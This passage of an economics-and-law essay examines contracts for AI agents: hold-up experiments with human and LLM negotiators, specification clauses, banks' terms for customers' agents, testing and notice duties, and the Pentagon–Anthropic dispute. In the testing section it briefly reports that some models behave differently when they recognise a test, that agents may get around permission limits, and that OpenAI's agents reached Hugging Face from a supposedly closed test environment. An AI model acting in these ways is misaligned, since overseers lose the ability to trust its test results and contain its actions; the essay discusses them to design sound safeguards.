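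An *option* gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy at 15. The buyer uses it only if the product is worth more than 15, which requires adaptation. If the seller adapts, the seller earns 15 − 8 = 7 and the buyer gains 22 − 15 = 7. Otherwise, no sale takes place and the seller earns nothing.

In theory, the protection disappears if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer. After the seller has spent the 8, the buyer declines to pay 15 and offers 1. The seller accepts, as it would without a contract, so a seller who foresees this does not adapt.

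The plain option therefore depends on both parties promising never to trade if the buyer lets the option lapse. Both would gain from breaking that promise, because an adapted product is still worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. Maskin and Tirole's assumption that parties can rule out renegotiation has the same problem.

### People and AI agents in the same game

Hoppe and Schmitz (*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, 2011) tested these contracts in a laboratory with 960 participants. Each pair played once, for euros. Yao, Yang and colleagues (*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) had AI agents play a game with the same structure. The table gives the share of pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted the product.

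| Contract | Should the seller adapt, in theory? | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| None, but both sides see 15 as a non-binding reference price | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, renegotiation allowed | No | 67.2% | 0% |

Many sellers invested when theory predicted that none would. More of them invested under the renegotiable option than without a contract, even though the buyer was free to name a low price in both cases. Some sellers may have trusted the buyer to be fair, but that alone does not explain the difference. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract price served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to.

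Fear of retaliation can also protect an investor. *Hold-up* (Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen, 2009) reports experimental support for the prediction that this fear protects investors only when they control the proceeds of the investment. A seller who still holds the product can punish an insulting offer by refusing to sell, at some cost to itself. Control therefore matters even when people care about more than money.

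Yao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and instructed each agent to maximise the profit of the company it represented. They wrote 96 business scenarios, such as the sale of a water treatment unit to an aquarium. They ran each scenario under all five arrangements with three pairings of models, for 1,440 games. In half the scenarios, all the amounts were three times as large. The agents saw each other's moves but not each other's reasoning.

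Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the plain option and in none of the 864 games with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. Buyers rejected every fixed-price contract. In one game with the renegotiable option, the seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

No seller adapted the product under the renegotiable option, so those games could not show how a buyer would have treated one who did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted it. None used the option, and none offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 or $66,000, so the sellers' pessimism was justified.

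Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit and replayed the games with no contract and with both options. The share of sellers who adapted did not change, so the instruction was not the reason for the result.

The agents might also have been repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. To check this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that, in some new games, the option price covered the seller's cost but was below the value of the unadapted product. The buyer would buy either way, so adapting only added a cost. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted, so they were not simply investing whenever the option price covered the cost. A test of the reverse case, in which adapting would secure the sale at a loss, was much weaker because only nine games reached the decision on whether to adapt, all with Opus as the seller.

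The study has other limits. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two agents, and Opus never played against itself. The human results come from a different experiment with its own procedures and incentives, so the comparison is inexact. The agents also knew every cost and value, which real companies rarely do.

Most importantly, the two sides met only once and could not gain or lose a reputation. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* models repeated dealings and finds that even a simple fixed-price contract can help support an investment that benefits the other party. Agents that expect to meet again might therefore behave differently.

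### Contracts negotiated by AI agents

Companies that let agents negotiate for them should be cautious about terms that depend on people's sense of fairness or resentment. The agents in these games relied entirely on what the contract enforced. Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) in which AI systems chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often preferred bonuses based on trust. Neither experiment shows how an agent would treat a human negotiator over several years, but a company should not assume that the other side's agent will return a favour.

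Yao and colleagues recommend an option without renegotiation, priced above both the seller's cost and the value of the unadapted product, but below the value of the adapted one. With the original numbers, the price would be between 10 and 22. The parties must be able to keep their promise not to renegotiate. A company can deny its agent the authority to make a second offer, but this protects the investor only if the company's managers cannot easily restore that authority after the investment is made.

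A company can also give the investor control over the price. In a further test, the buyer made the investment and faced a pricing program. Opus and Sol chose a profit-maximising level of investment when they could set the price, and invested nothing when the program set it. This agrees with Grossman and Hart's argument for giving control to the party whose investment matters most. Smaller models used this control badly. Given only the rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost an average of about $32,000 of an attainable profit of about $137,000, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of about $89,000. Most of Luna's loss came from naming prices far above the program's minimum.

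Safety work can be an investment of this kind too. A developer might test a model with one deployer's tools and permissions, which helps that deployer but no other customer. If the companies' agents set the price only after the testing, the developer's agent has little reason to recommend paying for the tests. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a separate payment for tests that an outside inspector can verify. For testing that nobody can verify, they have to rely on liability for the resulting losses or on the value of future business.

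## Specifying AI behaviour in advance

Companies can agree on many aspects of an AI system when they sign a contract, including which tests it must pass and what it may do. Suppose the deployer's contract with the retailer allows the agent to order only from suppliers on an attached list and to spend no more than $20,000 per order. If the agent sends a $35,000 order to a company that isn't on the list, the order proves the breach. The retailer doesn't need an expert to explain how the model works, and the deployer will probably settle because it can predict what a court would decide.

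Precise terms also make insurance easier to buy. A spending limit caps the size of any one mistaken order, and the insurer can check whether the deployer kept to it. An insurer would find it much harder to price a promise to "operate the agent responsibly".

### What detail costs

Detailed terms take time and money to write, and can add further costs if the plan has to change later. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) analyses this trade-off with a model based on private construction. A buyer chooses how complete a design to commission and how to pay the builder. Under a fixed price, the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it tries to keep costs down. Under a *cost-plus* contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, which gives the builder little reason to economise.

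Cost-plus contracts have an advantage when the design turns out to be wrong, because the builder can make the change and bill for it. Under a fixed price, the two sides have to agree a new price for every change, and they can waste a lot of time and money haggling.

An invented example shows how the two choices interact. A fixed price saves $70,000 through cheaper work, but a late change then costs $200,000 in delay and argument, compared with only $20,000 under cost-plus. A detailed design reduces the chance of a late change from 50% to 20%, and costs $30,000 for a simple project or $90,000 for a complex one. Each total in the table is the cost of the design plus the expected cost of changes, minus the $70,000 saving if the price is fixed.

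| Design and payment | Simple project | Complex project |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design, fixed price | $0 | $60,000 |
| Rough design, fixed price | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Detailed design, cost-plus | $34,000 | $94,000 |
| Rough design, cost-plus | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The buyer of the simple project should pay for a detailed design and fix the price, while the buyer of the complex project does better with a rough design and a cost-plus contract. A detailed design prevents $60,000 of expected losses from changes under a fixed price, but only $6,000 under cost-plus. Bajari and Tadelis also conclude that cost-plus contracts suit more complex projects.

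Changing a contract is expensive even in fairly routine work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis) studies bids for highway paving and estimates that adapting the contract cost an average of about 10% of the winning bid. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. It suggests that auctions can work badly for complex projects with incomplete designs, partly because bidding discourages contractors from sharing their expertise while the buyer is still designing the project. A deployer that invites bids on a finished list of requirements may similarly miss a developer's advice about how its model tends to behave.

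The construction model fits custom work, such as building an agent for one retailer, better than access to a standard AI model sold to thousands of customers. It covers changes to the work but not harm to outsiders. A deployer could still use it for retesting by paying the developer's actual costs after each update, since neither side knows at signing how many updates there will be or how much testing they will need.

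Even for a single clause, the parties must choose between a precise rule and a vague standard such as "reasonable care". Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, distinguish the front-end costs of negotiating and drafting a contract from the back-end costs of enforcing it. A precise rule costs more to draft but less to litigate than a vague standard. The parties always pay for drafting, but they pay for litigation only if a dispute reaches court. Suppose a rule costs $40,000 to draft and $100,000 to litigate, while a standard costs $5,000 to draft and $300,000 to litigate. The standard is then cheaper if the chance of litigation is below 17.5%.

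A court only needs to judge what actually happened, so standards are attractive for rare behaviour that nobody can foresee at signing, while rules suit frequent matters such as spending limits. However, courts have few precedents on what counts as reasonable for AI agents, so litigating a standard probably costs more for now than in a dispute over a late delivery.

Scott and Triantis suggest that parties can also reduce costs by agreeing who has to prove what in court, and how convincingly. For example, the developer has the test records for an update, so the contract could require the developer to prove that it tested the update with reasonable care, instead of requiring the deployer to prove that it didn't. Precise drafting doesn't always keep the parties out of court, as several long lawsuits over detailed IT contracts show.

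### What the standard contracts promise

Most AI contracts say little about how the system will behave. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack's post for Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for software sold as an online service (SaaS). The figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Sneider, who tracks AI vendors' terms, dates them to March 2025.

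| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS or wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Right to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity against claims that their product infringed someone's intellectual property.

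Mack writes that AI vendors often cap their liability below industry norms, but the figures don't support this because they show only how many contracts have a cap, not how large it is. The difference in warranties is more informative. A deployer without a documentation warranty may have no claim even if the model fails to do what the developer's manual describes. Mack had access to data from thousands of IT agreements but does not state how many were for AI, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little.

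Missing terms are also hard to score. As TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* points out, a contract that doesn't mention training on customer data might favour the vendor, because nothing forbids it, or the customer, because nothing permits it.

The largest developers are more generous than the average vendor about copyright. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced in 2023 that they would defend paying business customers against certain copyright claims, and Anthropic followed with its commercial terms of January 2024. These promises usually exclude claims arising from the customer's own material or modifications. Otherwise, the standard business terms give customers little protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclaimed any promise that output will be accurate, and have generally limited their liability to the fees of the previous twelve months. Developers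 also keep broad rights to update and retire models. They forbid some uses through separate policies, which can cause disputes, as between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

In the ordering-agent case, a copyright indemnity would pay nothing, because the agent didn't copy anyone's work. Covering copyright first makes some sense, because the developer chose the training data and the resulting risk is similar for all its customers, whereas the harm an agent can do depends heavily on the tools and permissions each deployer gives it. But this doesn't justify leaving the deployer with losses from an update that only the developer could have tested.

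Microsoft's copyright indemnity is a useful model for other risks because it comes with conditions. To qualify, customers that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service have had to take listed precautions, such as testing their product for copied material and keeping the results. A developer could offer to cover harm by AI agents on similar terms, for example to deployers that restrict the agents' permissions and keep logs.

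A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for AI procurement in 2023 and updated them in March 2025. There is a full version for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and a lighter version for others. Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the contract, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, explain how the system works and allow audits. These duties concern processes and evidence, so an auditor can check them even if nobody foresaw the behaviour in question. The clauses leave liability to the main contract, so a buyer that uses them still has to settle who pays. Business Law Today (2024) also advises American companies that buy AI to cover the vendor's liability and indemnities.

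### Banks and their customers' agents

American banks have recently used a much blunter form of specification. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the bank changed the terms of its digital services on 27 October. The terms bar third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials, and a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway takes on all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something nobody intended.

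Other banks wrote more detailed terms. Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November treat an agent's instructions as if the customer had given and approved them, even when they exceed what the customer allowed. Citi makes customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool or the tool leaks their login details, but these terms don't apply to Citi's own agents.

These clauses are easy to write and cover every possible behaviour, since the bank only has to show that an agent used access the customer had given it. But they put the loss on the customer, who can do little to prevent it except limit the agent's access or not use the agent. The customer cannot test the model, and the company that can is not a party to the bank's terms. A bank that bears none of the loss also has less reason to look for suspicious transfers, and may have a reason to blame a theft on an agent, because US rules limit consumers'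 losses from unauthorised transfers.

Those rules may also limit the new terms, which apply only as far as the law allows. Under the rules, known as Regulation E, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it and has not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

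This makes it important to prove when the customer withdrew the agent's access. Wells Fargo requires customers to keep evidence of this and produce it on request, and holds them responsible until it receives notice. The bank explains that customers can withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't always see them do so. The rule fits Scott and Triantis's approach, since it places the burden of proof on the party with the evidence. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on. Under a fair clause, a customer who had also notified the bank would not pay for what the agent did next.

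JPMorgan Chase also tries to bind the companies that collect its customers' data. In September 2026, its *Terms of Use* treated accessing account data through the bank's systems as agreement to indemnify the bank, including for data breaches at any company the collector shared the data with. A wholesaler could post similar terms on its website to gain a contractual claim against whoever operates an agent there. However, US courts often refuse to enforce website terms if visitors had no clear notice of them, and it is uncertain whether an agent's visit can bind the company operating it.

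### Terms that do not list behaviour

A contract can limit what an agent is able to do without predicting what it will do. For example, the deployer could promise that the agent's software can connect only to approved websites and that its accounts have no administrator rights. An inspector can check these settings before anything goes wrong. A promise that the agent "will not access unauthorised systems" is weaker because it can only be tested after a breach. Permission limits fail if the deployer grants broad access to save trouble, or if employees approve every request without reading it. An agent may also find a way around the limits. The contract should therefore require logs of every change in permissions and every blocked attempt.

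*Test thresholds* set a maximum failure rate for the model. The contract might require an updated model to complete 300 simulated ordering tasks without bypassing an access restriction. An outsider can repeat the test, but a model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks would still pass about 5% of the time, so a pass shows with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. At a rate just below 1%, an agent placing 10,000 orders a year would misbehave almost 100 times. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

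A developer can also train its model on the test or report only the best of several attempts, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. An independent tester can reduce these problems by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. The contract should also specify where the tests take place, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be closed.

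A contract can ban unannounced changes to the model by requiring the developer to give the deployer a month's notice and keep the old version available until the change. This gives the deployer time to run its own tests. To detect an unannounced change, a deployer that connects over the internet can't inspect the model's weights, but it can send the same questions every day and look for a shift in the answers. Answers vary somewhat even when the model hasn't changed, so this gives only statistical evidence. The contract should therefore also let an auditor inspect the developer's release records.

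Developers can get around such a ban by calling a change minor, or by keeping the weights and changing the standing instructions, tools or safety filters. The definition of a change should include all of these, as well as added abilities, which OpenAI's May 2025 clause does not cover. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice as soon as possible afterwards.

Finally, the contract can require the developer to run certain tests after each update and to report within a week any result that crosses an agreed threshold. A court can then check whether the developer ran the tests, what the results were and when it sent the report. A general promise to report any new capability the developer discovers would be harder to enforce, because it is hard to prove what its engineers knew. Such a promise may also discourage the developer from looking for new capabilities, or it might lead the developer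 to send so many warnings that nobody reads them. For harmful incidents, the deadline should run from the first internal alert, so that the developer cannot gain time by delaying its investigation.

### Better terms for the ordering agent

If the wholesaler recovers its full $4 million from the deployer, the deployer can reclaim up to $1 million from the developer under the existing cap, so it bears at least $3 million. It has good reason to restrict the agent's permissions, because this costs $50,000 and reduces its expected loss by at least $120,000 a year. But it may not do so if nobody tells it that the agent can now operate outside websites.

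A permission limit solves this without anyone having to foresee the update. If the agent can connect only to suppliers the retailer has approved, an unexpected ability to operate other websites is much less dangerous. The wholesaler had no contract with the retailer and would not have been on the list. Notice of the update could achieve the same result, but only if the developer recognised the new ability and the deployer acted on the notice in time.

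The developer still has too little reason to test. Once the deployer has restricted permissions, testing reduces the chance of a loss from 5% to 2%. Because the developer's liability is capped, this saves it only $30,000 a year, while testing costs $100,000. The contract can require the test and impose a penalty for skipping it. Skipping the test would leave the developer $70,000 better off, so if an inspector catches half of all skipped tests, the penalty must exceed $140,000. The developer must also owe the penalty in addition to its capped liability.

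| Terms | Precautions taken | Yearly cost of precautions and expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the deployer doesn't know about the update | None | $400,000 |
| List of approved websites | Deployer restricts permissions | $250,000 |
| List of approved websites and required test | Both | $230,000, plus the cost of inspection |

The list saves $150,000 a year. The required test saves only another $20,000, so it isn't worthwhile if drafting the clause and paying the inspector cost more. If the possible loss were $8 million, the test would save $140,000 a year before those costs. Companies should therefore start with permission limits and add required tests where the possible harm is large.

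The list will also need updating. If the retailer urgently needs a new supplier, the deployer may be tempted to give the agent access to the whole web. The contract should state who can approve a new website, and how quickly, so that the safe option of adding a single site is also practical.

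## Renegotiating when capabilities change

No list of approved websites will suit the retailer for the whole length of the contract, and the same is true of most terms written in advance. The companies could instead sign simple terms, wait to see what the system becomes able to do, and then change the contract by agreement. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. Both sides learn the new facts in time.
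2. New terms can leave both sides better off.
3. Bargaining costs less than the new terms are worth.

If all of these hold, there is little reason to pay lawyers to write clauses for events that may never happen.

### When a new deal pays

In the ordering-agent case, suppose both companies learn what the update does before the agent harms anyone, and they expect an injured outsider to recover its full loss. The deployer then restricts the agent's permissions without a new agreement. Testing would cost the developer $100,000 a year and save it only $30,000 because of the liability cap. It would also save the deployer $90,000. If the deployer pays $80,000 towards the tests, each company ends up $10,000 better off.

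This deal depends on both companies knowing about the new ability. The developer has its own test results and may have reason to keep quiet about them, while the deployer may find out only when the agent corrupts somebody's orders. By then the $4 million is gone, and the companies can only argue about who bears the loss.

Even well-informed companies bargain only over the losses they expect to bear. Suppose outsiders recover only half their losses on average because their claims are hard to prove. Testing that costs $100,000 and prevents $120,000 of harm would then save the two companies only $60,000 between them, so they will not pay for it. The wholesaler takes no part in the negotiations, and before the accident it does not know that it has anything at stake.

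The $20,000 gain from the original deal is also small, and it disappears if changing the $1 million licence costs more than 2% of the yearly fee. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate that adapting highway contracts costs about 10% of the winning bid. Hold-up can raise the cost of bargaining further.

### Contracts and feelings of entitlement

Some of the harm from renegotiating appears only after the parties have agreed. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, distinguish *perfunctory* performance, which satisfies the letter of a contract, from *consummate* performance, which also satisfies its spirit. A court can enforce only the first. A judge can find out whether a wedding caterer served food, but not whether the food was good. A caterer who feels cheated can skimp on ingredients or refuse a last-minute request, which Hart and Moore call *shading*. A developer's engineers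 could shade by answering the deployer's questions slowly, or by running the required tests and ignoring an odd result.

In this theory, the contract determines what people feel entitled to. If it allows only one outcome, both sides get what they expected. If it allows several, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best. Its *aggrievement* is the gap between that outcome and what it actually gets, and each dollar of aggrievement leads to shading that costs the other side θ dollars, where θ is between 0 and 1:

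buyer's final payoff = buyer's payoff under the chosen terms − θ × seller's aggrievement

Suppose a licence allows any fee between $1 million and $1.4 million after an update, and the companies settle on $1.1 million. The deployer resents paying $100,000 above the minimum, and the developer resents getting $300,000 less than the maximum. If θ is 0.25, shading costs the two companies a quarter of the combined $400,000, or $100,000. Changing the fee within the range would reduce one company's resentment by as much as it increased the other's, so only a narrower range would lower the total.

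A fixed fee avoids the quarrel but can prevent a useful trade. If the update makes the model too expensive to run at that fee, the developer may stop supplying it, and the two might lose a joint gain of $600,000. With these figures, a flexible fee that causes $100,000 of shading is worthwhile only if the chance of such a breakdown exceeds one in six. Hart and Moore infer that parties should fix matters on which their interests clash sharply, such as price, and leave more freedom over the nature of the goods.

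They admit that their assumptions about behaviour are strong and that no existing experiment supported exactly these. They also assume that the parties met in a competitive market, which makes the original terms seem fair, and became dependent on each other only afterwards.

### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. Each session had 15 rounds, and the computer reshuffled the groups of two buyers and two sellers every round so that nobody could build a reputation. The product was worth 140 points to a buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Normal quality cost the seller 20 points with 80% probability and 80 points otherwise. Low quality cost 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Anyone who failed to trade received 10 points.

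The buyer picked a type of contract before either side knew the cost. A *rigid* contract had a single price. A *flexible* contract had a minimum price, and the buyer later chose a price between that minimum and 140. Sellers competed for each contract in an auction that set the fixed price or the minimum, and both averaged about 40. A rigid contract therefore ruled out trade whenever the cost was high.

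*How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, combines the original sessions with new ones from 2013. When costs were low, sellers shaded in 6% of trades under rigid contracts and 23% under flexible ones. The student buyers chose the rigid contract 48% of the time, even though it lost them some trades, and averaged 79 points with it, compared with 72 with the flexible contract. If everyone were selfish, buyers would always choose the flexible contract, because they would average 93 points with it and 86 with the rigid one.

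Low pay cannot explain the shading, because sellers earned less under rigid contracts (18 points on average, against 25) and still shaded less. Two variations in the 2011 experiment support the theory more directly. Lowering the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95 reduced shading. When a random draw replaced the auction but produced similar prices, sellers shaded much more under rigid contracts, apparently because competition had made a low price acceptable. A deployer that chose among several developers may likewise resent a fixed fee less than one that had no alternative.

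Erlei and Reinhold also replicated the trade-off. They found more shading under both types of contract but the same advantage and drawback of each, according to Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*

### When buyers can talk or change the terms

The students in the original experiment could neither discuss prices nor change a contract. The follow-up allowed each of these in separate sessions.

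In one set, buyers with flexible contracts could announce what they planned to pay at each level of cost, without being bound by it. Shading under flexible contracts fell from 23% to 12% when costs were low, and buyers chose these contracts 70% of the time. But shading under rigid contracts was still only 4%, and flexible contracts were still no more profitable for buyers. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one provoked much more shading.

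In the other set, the buyer could replace the contract once the cost was known, free of charge and without the seller's consent.

| Contract and what happened | Share of trades with shading |
|---|---|
| Rigid, low cost | 6% |
| Flexible, low cost | 13% |
| Rigid, high cost, buyer raised the price to make trade possible | 15% |
| Flexible, high cost | 17% |
| Rigid, low cost, buyer cut the agreed price | 52% |
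| Flexible, low cost, buyer went below the agreed minimum | 55% |

Buyers saved 80% of the rigid contracts that high costs would otherwise have ended. Buyers averaged 85 points with rigid contracts and 81 with flexible ones. Sellers did not start to expect a higher price just because the buyer could offer one. Fehr and colleagues conclude that parties can sometimes do better by signing a simple contract and revising it when necessary than by building in flexibility from the start.

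Sellers reacted far worse to a change that only took money from them. Buyers tried this in 4% of rigid and 6% of flexible contracts with low costs, so the shading rates come from few cases. The difference is still large. A developer that uses an update as an excuse to raise the price should expect a similar reaction.

Changing the contract was much easier in the experiment than it is for companies. Everyone could see the seller's cost, and the buyer didn't have to persuade anybody. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people respond to new terms, but very little about how hard it is to agree on them.

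### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, failed to agree on new terms with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was already using special versions of Anthropic's Claude models through other contractors. Anthropic's terms for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

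That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract to buy AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept or be designated a *supply chain risk*, a label that US law provides for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

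Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Department would keep using Claude for up to six months while it moved to other suppliers. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department, nevertheless emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

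As Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, the Department had used two separate statutes, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and broken the statute's rules. She also wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

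The government won the other case. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

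### Lawful use, reliability and surveillance

The government argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. It objected to a company having a say. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may turn down the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system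 leaves commanders uncertain whether they can rely on it.

Anthropic argued that it knew its models' weaknesses better than its customer did. Amodei told the Department that, based on the company's training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic contended that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, so a limit to "lawful" uses would protect people less than it seemed to. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

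The government's point about vetoes is strong against a clause that requires a phone call during an operation, but weaker against a fixed list of exclusions, which commanders can plan around. Anthropic's argument about reliability draws on information that a developer has, but that argument should lapse once tests show that the model can do the job. Anthropic's argument about surveillance concerns what the law ought to allow. A supplier has no special authority on that question, although it can still decline to sell its model for surveillance.

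### Outside options, switching costs and power

Each side could manage without the other. The Department had other suppliers, and Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement. Two companies in this position would normally let the contract end, but the Department also threatened Anthropic's business with everyone else. In Grossman and Hart's model, cutting the other side's fallback by $100 million shifts $50 million of the bargain to the party making the threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic still refused. The model assumes that enough money can buy any concession, but Anthropic apparently did not treat these two concessions that way.

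Switching took time even for a buyer with this much power. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department was still moving its classified work to other models in September, more than six months after the order to stop. Lin found that a Claude model installed on the Department's systems does not change, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Most deployers lack this protection. A deployer that reaches a model over the internet depends on the developer's cooperation until it stops using the model.

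The Department also told the court that it could no longer trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. In Hart and Moore's terms, the Department feared extreme shading by an aggrieved supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. But once talks turn hostile, a customer may worry about any quality it cannot check, even if the supplier is doing its job properly.

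Some of this would not apply to a dispute between two companies. A private customer cannot order every federal agency to stop buying from a supplier, or invoke the Defense Production Act. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Department used a rarely invoked security statute, although it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The constitutional limits that Lin applied bind governments, not companies. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two exceptions were reasonable contract terms.

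The D.C. Circuit's ruling may still affect how other suppliers bargain with the government. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials warned the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A supplier that fears losing its other customers has good reason to give in early, regardless of what it knows about its model.

### Reviews, triggers and interim rules

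Companies can make renegotiation safer by agreeing at signing when it will happen, what it may cover and which terms apply in the meantime.

In a *scheduled review*, the companies meet on a fixed date to compare test results, incidents and new abilities. How often to hold one depends on the cost of waiting. In the ordering-agent case, restricting the agent's permissions saves $150,000 a year once the update arrives. If one such update arrives at a random time each year and nobody notices it until the next review, annual reviews leave the risk in place for an average of six months, and the expected cost is $75,000. Quarterly reviews cut this to about $19,000. The three extra meetings are worthwhile if each costs less than about $19,000.

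The evidence on shading is a reason to keep these reviews narrow. If every review reopens the fee, the contract effectively has a flexible price, and each side will arrive with its own idea of what it deserves. The parties could instead fix the fee, or a formula for it, and use reviews to discuss permissions, tests and monitoring. They can still change the fee by agreement if the original becomes unworkable, as the buyers in the Zurich experiment did.

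A *trigger clause* requires the companies to start talks when a particular event occurs, without waiting for the next scheduled date. A trigger such as "a material increase in capability" is broad, but the companies may disagree about whether it has happened. A new model version, an added tool or a test result above an agreed threshold is easier to prove. For the ordering agent, the companies could run a monthly test on a dummy website that is not on the approved list, and start talks if the agent places an order there. The talks should cover only the terms that the new ability affects, because otherwise either company could use a harmless update to reopen the whole deal.

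The contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic could have excluded use in autonomous weapons until an independent tester found that Claude met a reliability standard both sides had accepted. Such a trigger would not have settled their dispute over surveillance, which was more about law and principle than performance.

*Interim rules* govern the system while the companies negotiate, and they affect how much each company loses from delay. Suppose the ordering agent may use its new ability during the talks, neither company has taken precautions, and the old liability cap still applies. Each month of talks then costs the deployer $25,000 in expected losses but the developer only about $8,000, so the developer has less reason to hurry. If the ability stays off until they agree, the deployer avoids that risk, and neither company can profit from the ability by stalling.

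If the developer has replaced the whole model, switching off a new ability may be impossible. The contract should then keep the old version available or limit the agent's permissions. Either company might stall if it prefers the old terms, so the talks need a deadline. If they haven't agreed after 60 days, for example, an independent expert could decide on the precautions, or either company could leave with help moving its data and settings. The contract should also preserve claims that arose before the talks, because a party can sign them away in a hurried compromise, as Queensland did when it settled over a failed payroll system.

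## Promises kept for the sake of future business

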